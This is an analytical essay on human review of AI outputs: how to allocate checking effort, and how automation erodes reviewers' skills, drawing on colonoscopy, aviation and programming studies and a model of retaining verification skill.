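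These counts do not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI. Charlotin generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so the database misses whatever judges and opponents overlooked. The growth could reflect wider use of AI and closer attention from judges as well as careless checking.

*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers keep verifying because sanctions make skipping the check more expensive than doing it. Sanctions matter because the person who pays for a review often does not suffer the harm it would prevent. For example, if a publisher pays for review but readers bear most of the harm from errors, the publisher will review too little even if it calculates its own costs perfectly. A fine shifts some of the cost of that harm to whoever decides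 how much to check.

### Choosing what to review

An organisation that lacks the time or money to check every output equally can sort its outputs into risk tiers and spend more time where an error would do more harm. Suppose 50 of the newsroom's 200 briefs accuse a named person of something, and an error in one of these does 40 hours' worth of harm, while an error in any other brief does two hours' worth. If errors are spread evenly, the editors' time and the harm from missed errors add up to about 80 hours a day when editors check the facts in all 200 briefs, and about 41 when they check only the 50.

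The newsroom accepts the six errors a day in the other 150 briefs, and those briefs would need an AI label in the EU. It also has to sort the briefs correctly, because even a harmless-looking restaurant review could include a case of food poisoning that the model invented.

Confidence thresholds direct reviewers to outputs that are more likely to be wrong. If the 40 drafts with the lowest model confidence contain five of the eight errors, fact-checking those 40 takes about 3.1 hours per error caught. If the model's confidence is unrelated to its errors, that rises to 9.8 hours, the same as for checking every draft. Either way, no one checks the drafts in which the model is confident but wrong.

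Sorting examinations by an AI's risk score worked very well in the MASAI breast-screening trial, where it cut reading by 44 percent. About 90 percent of examinations in the AI-supported group went to a single radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, so each examination averaged about 1.1 readings instead of the usual two.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), reports the final results. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds or within two years were 12 percent less common with AI support than under standard reading. The trial's limit was a 20 percent increase, and the margin of error extended to an 18 percent increase, so the result narrowly rules out a loss that large. In the cost rule's terms, AI support reduced reading time, raised d from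 73.8 to 80.5 percent and left f at 1.5 percent.

Most women in that group did not have a second radiologist, who might have noticed what the first one missed. The trial found no sign that this did harm overall. But the AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the trial cannot show how much of the higher detection came from sorting.

Random sampling takes little time but protects few people. If the newsroom fact-checks 20 briefs a day, chosen at random, it spends under seven hours a day and catches at least one error on about half of days. The sample is useful mainly for measuring the error rate, including among outputs that nobody else reads. To show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below the 0.85 percent in Lijo's example, reviewers would need to check 352 drafts without finding an error, which would take this newsroom almost 18 days.

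Review on appeal relies on the people affected to find errors, which can be inefficient when one output reaches many people. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-written course materials, favours having a tutor check them once before release rather than leaving students to check them. The cost per student is lowest in large courses, because one check serves everyone.

Online platforms rely heavily on appeals because they handle far more posts than people could review. Suppose a platform removes a million posts a day, 5 percent of them wrongly, and a moderator needs two minutes to review each removal. Reviewing every removal would take more than 4,000 eight-hour shifts a day. If users appeal 3 percent of removals, reviewing only the appeals would take 125 shifts. If half of those appeals succeed, the platform restores 15,000 posts and leaves 35,000 wrongful removals in place.

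In spring 2020, when the pandemic kept many of its reviewers away from work, YouTube let software remove more videos without human review. Removals almost doubled to 11.4 million in the second quarter. According to figures YouTube published that August, uploaders appealed fewer than 3 percent of the removals. YouTube reinstated about half of the appealed videos, up from about 25 percent in the previous quarter.

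Those figures don't show how many removals were wrong overall. The share may be less than half, since people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. But the other 97 percent may also include mistakes, because some users never learn that they can appeal or don't think it worth the trouble. A video about today's protest may be of little use by the time a moderator restores it. A harmful post that the software leaves up gets a human review only if somebody reports it.

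To estimate how many unappealed content removals were wrong, a platform has to review a random sample of them. Cancer screening programmes eventually learn about many of the cases they missed because the cancers appear, but a wrongful removal that nobody appeals leaves no such evidence.

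## How automation weakens the skills that reviewers need

The cost rule treats the share of errors that a reviewer detects as fixed. That share may fall over the years, because the automated system takes over the work that taught reviewers to recognize errors. A benefits office could keep the same caseworkers, give them the same time for each file, and still catch fewer mistakes every year.

### Bainbridge's argument

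The classic statement of this worry is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers who regard the human operator as slow and unreliable automate every task they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not automate, and also has to watch the automatic system and take over if it fails.

But the routine work kept the operator skilled. An experienced operator adjusts a process to a new level in a few smooth steps, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Bainbridge argues that an expert who has only been watching may have become a beginner again. Knowledge fades too, because quick recall depends on frequent use. People learn how a plant works by acting on it and seeing what happens, so they retain little from classroom lessons alone.

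The operator has to step in when something has gone wrong, which usually calls for unusual actions at short notice. This takes more skill than an ordinary shift of manual control, but automation has weakened the operator's skills.

Managers may not notice this loss of skill for years, because the first people to supervise an automated plant are former manual operators who still have their old skills. Their successors lack that experience. The more reliable the system is, the less practice anyone gets, so Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training.

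The argument does not apply everywhere. If a plant can shut itself down with little loss, nobody has to take over. Similarly, a newsroom whose model breaks down can leave its minor briefs unpublished for an hour, but a benefits office soon does serious harm if it stops paying. The argument also does not apply where alarms go off all day, because operators then get plenty of practice.

A reviewer in the loop also handles cases all day, while Bainbridge's operator steps in only in emergencies. This regular practice keeps some of the reviewer's knowledge fresh. Whether it keeps enough fresh depends on how much of the work that was automated she still does when reviewing, and approving a recommendation can involve very little of it.

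### Four failures that look alike

Reviewers can miss errors for reasons other than lost skill. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) distinguishes people whose competence has deteriorated from people who have not followed the current situation and people who defer to the automated aid. A fourth group is the later generation that Bainbridge described, who never acquired the skill.

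| Failure | In the benefits office | A test that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Deskilling | A caseworker used to spot income counted twice and no longer does | His results without the system, now and before it arrived |
| Never acquiring the skill | A new colleague has never assessed a claim from scratch | Her results without the system, compared with those of people who trained without it |
| Losing track of the situation | He takes over fifty half-finished claims and does not know who has already sent evidence | His results at takeover, and again after he has read the case histories |
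| Deferring to the machine | He would spot the mistake alone, but the system approved the claim | His results on similar files with wrong advice and with no advice |

Most of these tests measure unaided performance, which is how well a person does the task without the automated aid. Planted errors alone cannot show whether a reviewer has lost skill or is deferring to the system. Suppose a caseworker caught 80 percent of faulty files before the system arrived and now catches 50 percent of the planted ones. If he still catches 80 percent with the system switched off, he has kept his skill but defers to the system, and recording his own judgement before seeing its output might help. If he catches 50 percent either way, he has lost skill and needs practice.

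The experiments in which an automated aid's wrong suggestions misled radiologists measured deference to the aid. Evidence of deskilling has to come from people who have become used to an aid and then work without it.

### Colonoscopy

Doctors perform colonoscopies partly to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it for some colonoscopies but not others.

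*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI software was introduced with 648 from the three months after. All were performed without the software. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. At the old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. The 19 doctors were experienced, each having performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

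The margin of error runs from a fall of 1.6 points to a fall of 10.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Other explanations are harder to rule out in a before-and-after comparison. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the paper does not make clear whether the centres assigned all the later unaided patients at random. The paper also omits how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the instrument, which could affect how much they found.

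The patients also differed, with women making up 62 percent of the earlier group and 55 percent of the later one. Doctors find more adenomas in men, so this difference should have raised the later rate. The fall remained after statistical adjustment, though adjustment cannot account for unrecorded differences. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, but with roughly 50 before and 40 after, only a large change would have been detectable.

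Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, raised two further doubts in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*. The number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the software arrived, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also argued that three months is a very short time to lose a skill built over 27 years.

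Osmani's figures also make lack of practice an unconvincing explanation. Of the 1,382 later examinations, 648 were unaided, only about a fifth fewer than before. A change of habit is more plausible. Zhou mentions an eye-tracking study in which viewers' eyes travelled less across colonoscopy videos when detection software was on. A doctor who has got used to searching less might continue to do so when the software is off. The effect on patients would be the same either way, but a doctor could probably correct a bad habit faster than relearn a lost skill.

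Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no such decline over three years at a single Japanese centre. The centre installed detection software in half of its examination rooms, and the researchers compared 2,356 patients examined with it to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. They based their conclusion about deskilling on the unaided examinations. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least a quarter of patients before the software was installed got better at unaided detection, while the others showed no significant change.

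An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that the study included no beginners and that developers of the software were on the research team.

In a published letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) pointed out that, in the same data, doctors working without the software had found significantly more large adenomas than doctors using it, and invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. They suggest that the software distracts doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths.

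In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues answered that there were few cancers, 31 in the unaided group and 16 in the aided one. The cancers averaged 20.6 millimetres across, so a doctor would hardly need software to see them, and Okumura and colleagues think it more likely that the patients in the two groups differed in some unmeasured way. The quoted rates of high-grade adenomas, 4.6 percent unaided and 3.0 percent aided, exaggerate the gap. The groups were equal in size and had 79 and 72 of these growths, so the rates appear to be shares of the growths found, not of the patients. The software's extra small finds would then have lowered the aided rate and accounted for most of the difference.

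The gap in cancers is harder to dismiss, because chance alone would produce one that size only about once in 25 times. But this dispute is about what doctors miss while the software is on, and Henry and East do not contest that detection without it held up.

A 2026 prospective trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, also found no significant change in unaided polyp detection after exposure to AI. It covered 5,013 examinations by seven inexperienced and six experienced doctors.

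One study found a decline and two did not. Long-term deskilling in colonoscopy is a reasonable worry, but the evidence for it is weak. Neither the Polish nor the Japanese study tested the situation that concerned Bainbridge most, because the doctors in both kept doing about half of their examinations without the software. A hospital that used it for every patient for ten years could see a very different result.

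### Airline pilots

Pilots have long worked with heavy automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and removed their automatic aids in stages.

When flying by hand, the pilots still read their instruments and held course, height and speed fairly well, although only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the display that shows which way to steer turned off. They did worse at the thinking that manual flight requires, especially keeping track of where they were and what came next. Without the computer that normally handles navigation, seven pilots misjudged the point at which they had to abandon an approach, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one got through the whole navigation test without a significant error, although 15 could still tune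 the old radio equipment.

Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the warnings for faulty instruments and then made instruments fail. Almost every pilot said aloud that something was wrong. But when one altimeter lagged, five of the 16 pilots did not compare it with the others, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. When a compass display was wrong, only nine worked out the problem. Reviewers can likewise notice that a score is odd but approve it because they cannot work out why.

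The study tested each pilot once and had no earlier results for comparison, so it did not measure a decline. The pilots said they had received considerable training in the older navigation methods and no longer practised them, which makes forgetting likely. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues think pilots who keep following the flight while the computer navigates may preserve their skill, but inattentive pilots may also navigate worse with any equipment.

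Better evidence of actual decline comes from a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe. Researchers trained pilots to proficiency, kept them from flying for four months and retested them. The pilots' hand-eye skills held up well, but their memory for procedures and ability to keep track of the flight deteriorated significantly. Gan and Gan cite later research that also found that mental skills fade faster than physical ones.

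Manual skills still benefit from practice. Gan and Gan also cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent practice predicted the quality of a manual landing approach better than total flying experience did. Regulators therefore require pilots and reactor operators to maintain a minimum amount of recent practice.

This refines Bainbridge's second premise. Well-learned physical skills seem to survive disuse better than Bainbridge suggests, but this gives little reassurance about caseworkers or editors, whose work is almost entirely mental.

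### People who are still learning

Someone who learns a job with AI from the start may never acquire the skill a reviewer needs. To test this, Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could ask a chatbot that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

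The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. That is about 15 percent of the maximum (the paper's rounded figure is 17 percent), or 0.74 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, although all 26 of its members finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

The largest gap was in questions about finding faults in code, the skill a person needs to check a program that AI has written. Shen and Tamkin's explanation is that programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, so they learned what the errors meant. This fits Bainbridge's account of how knowledge grows.

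Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the chatbot. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns. In three, programmers asked about concepts, requested explanations along with the code, or had the code written and then questioned the chatbot until they understood it. These groups averaged 65 to 86 percent. Those who had the chatbot do the work or fix the bugs averaged 24 to 39 percent. However, each group had only two to seven members, and the people who asked for explanations may simply have been more eager to learn.

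The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, now an old model. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents that do a whole task on their own, because working out what to ask a chatbot takes some thought about the problem.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Participants first practised on fraction problems or reading questions, some with an AI assistant that could give the answer immediately. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more questions. Participants could skip any question, and there was no penalty for wrong answers.

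| Experiment | Solved without AI: AI group | Solved without AI: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved version | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but participants with AI could reach three by copying the AI's answers. The rule removed 43 people from the control group and only six from the AI group, so more weak performers stayed in the AI group. The second experiment instead used a test before the practice. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6, or from 0.45 to 0.20 standard deviations, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. In the reading experiment, both differences were significant, at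 0.42 standard deviations each.

The control group probably did better because it had warmed up on a dozen problems, while many people in the AI group had not really tried any. Adults do not forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes. In the second experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers, and these people later solved 65 percent of the problems on their own. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, almost the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison does not prove that hints are harmless.

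Liu and colleagues tested people immediately afterwards and note that the effect could fade within hours or build up with daily use. For a benefits office, the experiments are most directly relevant when the system goes down. Staff who have been accepting its answers may then find ordinary claims more tiresome than they used to and give up on them sooner.

Shen and Tamkin cite an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which people wrote social media posts, performance reviews and welcome emails. Generative AI improved their texts, but the improvement did not last once they wrote by themselves. They failed to learn from the assistance rather than losing ability. Zhou mentions another study in which people who wrote essays with ChatGPT showed the lowest brain engagement, but low engagement during a task does not show that they write worse later. Neither study settles whether an editor who spends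 a year approving AI drafts gets worse at recognising a bad one.

### When losing a skill is acceptable

Some skills can lapse without much harm. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz partly because programmers who forget the exact syntax can easily look it up. Sánchez describes a trial in which software screened 900 people with diabetes for eye damage, with no specialist checking its readings. The software detected the damage in 87 percent of the people who had it and correctly cleared 91 percent of those who did not. A clinic that uses such software has little reason to keep its general staff practised at reading retinal images.

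This reasoning works if nobody needs the skill to check the output, take over from the system, or learn another skill. A calculator can add fractions, but Liu and colleagues point out that pupils who never master fractions cannot go on to algebra. A caseworker may never again need to write a refusal letter himself, but writing hundreds of them may be how he learned where claims usually go wrong. Gan and Gan accept that simulations or exercises could replace this kind of routine work, provided somebody checks that people learn the same things from them.

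Assistance can also teach. In Okumura's study, the doctors who were better at detection improved even without the software, and the group's reply cites a study in which trainees who used detection software early in their training later performed better colonoscopies. Marks on a screen may teach well because the doctor sees at once what she overlooked and can look again. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which pupils who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse when they later worked alone, but a version designed as a tutor reduced the harm.

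People are more likely to learn from assistance when they attempt the task themselves and see how their attempt compares. A duty editor who receives a finished draft does not make that attempt. If the draft omits the most important fact in the press release, nothing on the screen will show the omission.

A patient examined with detection software cares what the doctor finds with it, not what she would have found without it. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which the software raised the adenoma detection rate from 36.7 to 44.7 percent. If this gain of 8 points is real, and the software also lowers doctors' detection rate by 6 points whenever it is off, as in the Polish study, the average rate would still rise as long as doctors used the software in more than about 43 percent of examinations.

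Both numbers are uncertain. At Zhou's own hospital, a trial found no significant benefit, and the unit stopped using the software. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the gain in other trials could be overstated if doctors in the unaided groups had already lost skill from using AI elsewhere. It is also unclear whether finding more tiny growths prevents cancer.

Even so, the reply is good where the aid is almost always available and studies have measured results with it in use, including the harm from its own mistakes. It is much weaker where the reviewer's job is to catch those mistakes. A caseworker who can no longer assess a claim alone can do little to correct a system that has assessed it wrongly. His results with the system may still improve for years, because the system, as it gets better, makes fewer mistakes for him to miss.

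## How much skill an organisation must keep, and how it can keep it

An organisation can slow the loss of skill by paying for practice and training. Gan and Gan built a mathematical model of how much it will choose to pay when people check work with the help of an automated tool. Suppose the newsroom buys software that compares each AI draft with the press release and highlights statements that don't match. The duty editor then uses both the highlights and her own skill to find errors, but she has only her skill if the tool breaks down.

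### Why a better tool leaves less skill

A better tool leaves fewer errors for the editor to find herself, so an extra hour of training prevents fewer mistakes but costs the same. A newsroom that weighs the cost against the benefit will train its editors less, and they will be less skilled when the tool fails.

This can happen even when managers are careful. The managers in the model foresee that skill will fade and bear the full cost of every missed error, but they still keep less skill because it has become less useful on most days.

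The argument works only if the editor's skill also helps while the tool is running. If her skill mattered only during breakdowns, a better tool would not by itself make it less valuable.

### Putting a number on skill

Gan and Gan measure skill with the sensitivity index d′ ("d-prime"), which shows how well someone can tell faulty drafts from sound ones. In the underlying model, every draft arouses some suspicion in the editor. Her suspicion follows a bell curve for sound drafts and another of the same width, but with a higher average, for faulty ones. d′ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. She rejects any draft that arouses more than a certain amount of suspicion.

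Test results are enough to calculate it:

d′ = z(share of faulty drafts she rejects) − z(share of sound drafts she rejects)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.282 and z(5%) is −1.645. To catch 90 percent of errors while rejecting only 5 percent of sound drafts, an editor needs a d′ of 1.282 + 1.645 = 2.926 (the two parts are rounded). The caseworker who caught 80 percent of wrong recommendations and rejected 10 percent of correct ones had a d′ of about 2.12. Someone who rejects drafts at random has a d′ of zero, however many errors they stop.

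### The model in symbols

Independent sources of evidence add up when d′ is squared:

d′² = B + K + G

B is what a person without special training can see, K is specialised skill, and G is the tool's contribution, which falls to zero when the tool is down. The share of errors detected is Φ(d′ − a), where Φ is the inverse of z. The value of a depends on the false-alarm rate the organisation accepts, and is 1.645 for a rate of 5 percent.

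Skill carries over from one period to the next according to

next period's K = qK + u

where q is the share of skill that survives and u is what new practice and training add. The organisation chooses u to minimise the cost of practice and training plus the expected harm from missed errors.

Let m be the chance of missing an error while the tool works. The result rests on the condition

∂²m / ∂K∂G > 0

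More skill lowers m, but the condition means it lowers m less when the tool is better. For example, if B is 0.25 and the false-alarm rate is 5 percent, raising K from 2 to 3 adds about 12 percentage points to detection without a tool, 7.5 points with a weak tool (G = 2.25), and only about 0.1 points with a strong one (G = 16).

### What happens when the tool fails

Gan and Gan compared three simulated organisations that differ only in the quality of their tool. Each starts after its tool has worked for a long time.

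| Tool | Routine work kept as practice | Errors detected, tool working | When it first fails | 5 periods later | 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the strong tool detects almost all errors while the tool works, but only 21.5 percent when the tool first fails. People with no specialised training would detect 12.6 percent. The organisation starts rebuilding skill at once and has nearly caught up after ten periods.

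These figures are simulated. Gan and Gan chose the inputs for illustration, including a tool that is down a fifth of the time and a 15 percent loss of skill per period without practice. The table shows that a sensible organisation could end up badly prepared, but not how often real ones do or how large the drop would be.

The strong tool is still better on average. Over a long simulated history, the organisation with the strong tool misses 8.8 percent of all errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the one with the weak tool. But during breakdowns it misses more, 41.3 percent compared with 23.0 percent.

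Preparation also depends on how long breakdowns last. A tool that fails on one random day in five has about the same total downtime as one that fails for ten weeks in a row each year. If failures are scattered, a failure today makes one tomorrow no more likely, so managers have the same reason to train whether or not the tool is working. If failures last, managers have more reason to train once one has begun, because it will probably still be going on when the training takes effect. They have less reason while the tool works, which is when the organisation would have to build a reserve.

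An organisation that bears only part of the harm, such as a publisher whose errors mostly hurt its readers, keeps even less skill. In the simulation with the medium tool, an organisation that bears 30 percent of the harm detects 23 percent of errors when the tool first fails, compared with 50 percent for one that bears all of it.

### Why retraining comes too late

A newsroom might plan to retrain its editors if the tool ever fails. Suppose it needs a skill level of 1 to meet its standard, editors lose 10 percent of their skill each month, and training takes four months to have any effect. If the tool fails in January and training starts the same day, the training will first help in May.

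If the editors' skill starts at exactly 1, it falls to 0.90 in February, 0.81 in March and 0.729 in April. To still be at 1 in April, it must start at 1 / 0.9³, or about 1.372. In general, the starting level must be the required level divided by q^(L−1), where L is the delay before training helps. With a delay of eight months, the editors' skill would need to start at about 2.09.

A newsroom may require its editors to always detect at least half of errors without the tool, at a 5 percent false-alarm rate. Because of the four-month delay, they should be able to detect about 60 percent on the day the tool fails.

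The calculation assumes that nothing restores skill in the meantime. That is probably too pessimistic for an editing desk, where editors get practice during a breakdown because they have to check drafts unaided. Training already under way, or a colleague on loan from another desk, would further reduce the reserve needed. But editors still have to rely on the skill they have kept for any decision they make before help arrives.

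### Accepting more false alarms

During a breakdown, rejecting drafts more readily can partly make up for missing skill. In the simulation, when the strong tool first fails, the organisation using it detects 21.5 percent of errors if it accepts false alarms on 5 percent of sound work, and 50.6 percent with the same skill if it accepts them on 20 percent. Detecting 90 percent of errors requires a K of 8.31 at the lower false-alarm rate and 4.26 at the higher one, so accepting more false alarms roughly halves the skill needed.

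The newsroom with 200 drafts a day, of which eight contain an error, could use this as an emergency measure. Raising the false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 percent would mean rejecting about 29 more sound drafts a day, which would take reporters 12 hours to rewrite at 25 minutes each. With the detection rates above, editors would catch about 2.3 more errors a day, or one for roughly every five hours of rewriting. That is reasonable for a week but a heavy workload as a permanent arrangement. The extreme version is to publish nothing until the tool is back, which requires no checking skill.

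### Lowest expected cost or a guaranteed minimum

An organisation that minimises its expected cost gives little weight to rare breakdowns of the tool. A promise to detect at least half of errors whenever the tool is down applies however rare breakdowns are.

Gan and Gan calculate how much this guarantee adds to the cost of the cheapest policy. It adds nothing with the weak or medium tool, because organisations with those tools already keep enough skill. With the strong tool it adds 0.106 per period to a cost of 0.701, or about 15 percent. The total of 0.807 is still a third lower than the 1.203 for the medium tool, so an organisation could switch from the medium tool to the strong one, adopt the guarantee and still reduce its costs, at least with these invented inputs.

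A guarantee also has a practical advantage, because a minimum detection rate doesn't require two estimates that managers need to minimise expected cost. The first is how often the tool will fail and for how long, which few managers have seen enough failures to know. The second is whether errors become more common during failures, as they might if one faulty software update disabled the checking tool and made the drafts worse.

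The argument against a guarantee is that keeping human skill may be an expensive way to get through a breakdown, when the organisation might be able to use a second tool or let the work wait. Gan and Gan say that their model does not justify giving people as much of the work as possible.

### When the model fails

In the model, skill and the tool are substitutes, but they can also reinforce each other. If the software highlights the phrase "released under investigation", that helps an experienced court reporter, who knows that this differs from being charged, more than it helps a novice who doesn't. A tool that highlights more such phrases could therefore make experience more valuable and give the newsroom a reason to keep more of it. A newsroom can test for this by checking whether the tool raises d′² more for its skilled editors than for the others.

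Very strict limits on false alarms can cause a similar reversal. If the organisation tolerates a false-alarm rate of less than about 2.3 percent, then over some range each piece of evidence makes the next one more useful. This happens only where fewer than half of the errors are detected. The original result therefore still holds if people without specialised skill can detect at least half of the errors with the working tool.

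The sum B + K + G also holds only if the editor and the tool make independent mistakes. If both rely on a press release that names the wrong street, neither will catch the error. The model leaves out automation bias too, so an editor who defers to the tool will do worse than the sum predicts.

Finally, the model assumes people know when the tool has failed. A tool can stop recognising errors without anyone noticing, for example because the police have changed the format of their press releases. This is more dangerous than a failure people know about, because nobody starts retraining or checks more carefully.

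The colonoscopy and airline studies do not test the model's mechanism, because none of them shows an organisation cutting practice after getting a better tool and its staff losing skill as a result. Gan and Gan propose introducing a tool to teams in random order and testing everyone's skill without it, both before and after it is introduced. If cheap training preserved skill, the problem would be much smaller than the simulation suggests.

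### Practice requirements for reactor operators and pilots

*Licenses*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires nuclear reactor operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per calendar quarter. Operators who fall short must work 40 hours under the direction of a qualified colleague, including a complete tour of the plant, before they return to their normal duties.

These shifts alone would not prepare anyone for an emergency, because a quiet shift counts as much as an eventful one. Operators must therefore also pass an operating test every year and complete a requalification programme, with a written examination, at least every two years. They practise responding to a loss of coolant and a loss of electrical power every year, and to an automatic control system malfunction every two years, usually on a simulator if the exercise cannot be done at the plant. The plant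 keeps their examination answers and test results until their licence is renewed.

This takes a lot of time. Southern Nuclear (2021), which runs reactors, reports that its operators spend one week in training for every five weeks of work. The rules may change, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) lists them among the regulations that the agency is revising.

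Airline pilots have a lower minimum. *Pilot qualification*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a pilot to have made three takeoffs and three landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days, either in the aircraft or in a simulator. A pilot who has not must make three of each supervised by a check pilot, with a simulated engine failure on at least one takeoff. The check pilot must then certify that the pilot is proficient.

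The rule requires a certain number of takeoffs and landings but does not specify how much of each the pilot must fly by hand. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to give pilots more manual practice. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, reported that the FAA had no way to determine how often pilots flew manually. Officials estimated that automation was in use 90 percent of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported the figure.

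Only two of the nine airlines that the auditors visited had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two of the nine discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One of these allowed it in "low-threat" environments, but its managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments. A pilot who conducted tests told the auditors that even during the tests, most pilots switched on the autopilot as soon as they could.

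Asking pilots about their practice would not have been enough to judge their skill either. The auditors cite a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80 percent of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. When the pilots flew with basic instruments only, the group's average scores on different manoeuvres ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 out of 5, below the FAA's standard of 4.

The FAA replied that a new training rule required more manual flying. The auditors answered that the FAA had not explained how it knew the extra training would be enough.

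The FAA's non-binding *Flightpath Management* (2022) later advised airlines to encourage manual flying on ordinary flights and assess it regularly. It warns against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them. It also cautions that familiar, repetitive test exercises may not measure a pilot's true skill.

The FAA is right that a quota of hours does not guarantee skill. But an airline that neither tracks nor tests its pilots' manual flying cannot know whether they are getting enough practice. Gan and Gan propose starting with a detection target, testing people against it without their tools, and adjusting the amount of practice to the results.

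### A programme for an editing desk

Mitchell and colleagues argue that organisations that use AI agents need procedures to preserve their staff's expertise. A newsroom could model such procedures on the reactor rules. Suppose the checking tool cuts a fact-check from 20 minutes to 12, so that 200 drafts take seven editors a total of 40 hours a day.

The newsroom first sets a testable target. For example, its editors must catch 75 percent of wrong names, ages and charges without the tool, while rejecting no more than 5 percent of sound drafts. This requires a d′ of 1.645 + 0.674, or about 2.32.

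Every day, the system picks 20 drafts at random and hides the tool's highlights. The editor checks each draft and records her verdict before seeing the highlights. This gives her unaided practice and immediate feedback, and every draft still gets the tool's help before it goes out.

Each quarter, a colleague plants 100 faulty drafts among those that editors review unaided and another 100 in their ordinary work. The planted errors should vary so that editors cannot learn to spot the test. A second editor checks whether a sample of rejected drafts deserved rejection, because counting only caught errors would reward an editor who rejected everything.

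If an editor has done fewer than 150 unaided checks in a quarter, perhaps because she was on leave, or if her results are clearly poor, she checks 40 drafts unaided beside an experienced colleague before returning to her usual work.

One quarter's test results are imprecise. Suppose the desk catches 68 of the 100 errors planted in unaided work and rejects 5 percent of sound drafts. Its d′ is about 2.11, which is below the target, but the margin of error runs from about 1.84 to 2.39, so the desk could still be meeting the target. One quarter's results can expose a serious weakness, but a slow decline will show up only over several quarters. The results also provide very little information about any one editor, who will have seen only about 14 of the planted errors. A separate test with 100 faulty and 100 sound drafts would take each editor 67 hours and would still leave a margin of error of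 about half a point either way.

The same planted drafts can test the tool. If its d′ falls from one quarter to the next, the tool may have failed unnoticed. The newsroom can also check whether editors make full use of the tool. With the medium tool in Gan and Gan's illustration, unaided editors have a d′² of 2.71 and the tool has 6.25, so together they should have a d′² of 8.96 and detect 91 percent of errors. If they detect only 86 percent, either the editors defer to the tool too much or the two tend to miss the same errors.

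| Part of the programme | Extra hours per quarter |
|---|---|
| Checking 20 drafts a day unaided, then with the tool (10 extra minutes each) | 303 |
| Writing 200 faulty drafts (15 minutes each) and checking them | 107 |
| Second opinions on 260 rejected drafts (10 minutes each) | 43 |
| One supervised return | 27 |
| Total | 480 |

The programme adds about 13 percent to the desk's checking time and takes up a fifth of the time the tool saves. That is less than reactor operators spend on training, but most newsrooms would find it a lot.

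Whether the programme saves more time than it takes depends on how often the tool fails. If it raises unaided detection from 50 to 75 percent and there are eight faulty drafts a day, editors catch two more errors on each day without the tool. If each error does harm equivalent to 15 hours of work, the newsroom recovers its 480 hours only if the tool is down for at least 16 days a quarter. This estimate leaves out the benefit of discovering an unnoticed decline in the tool's performance, which could be larger.

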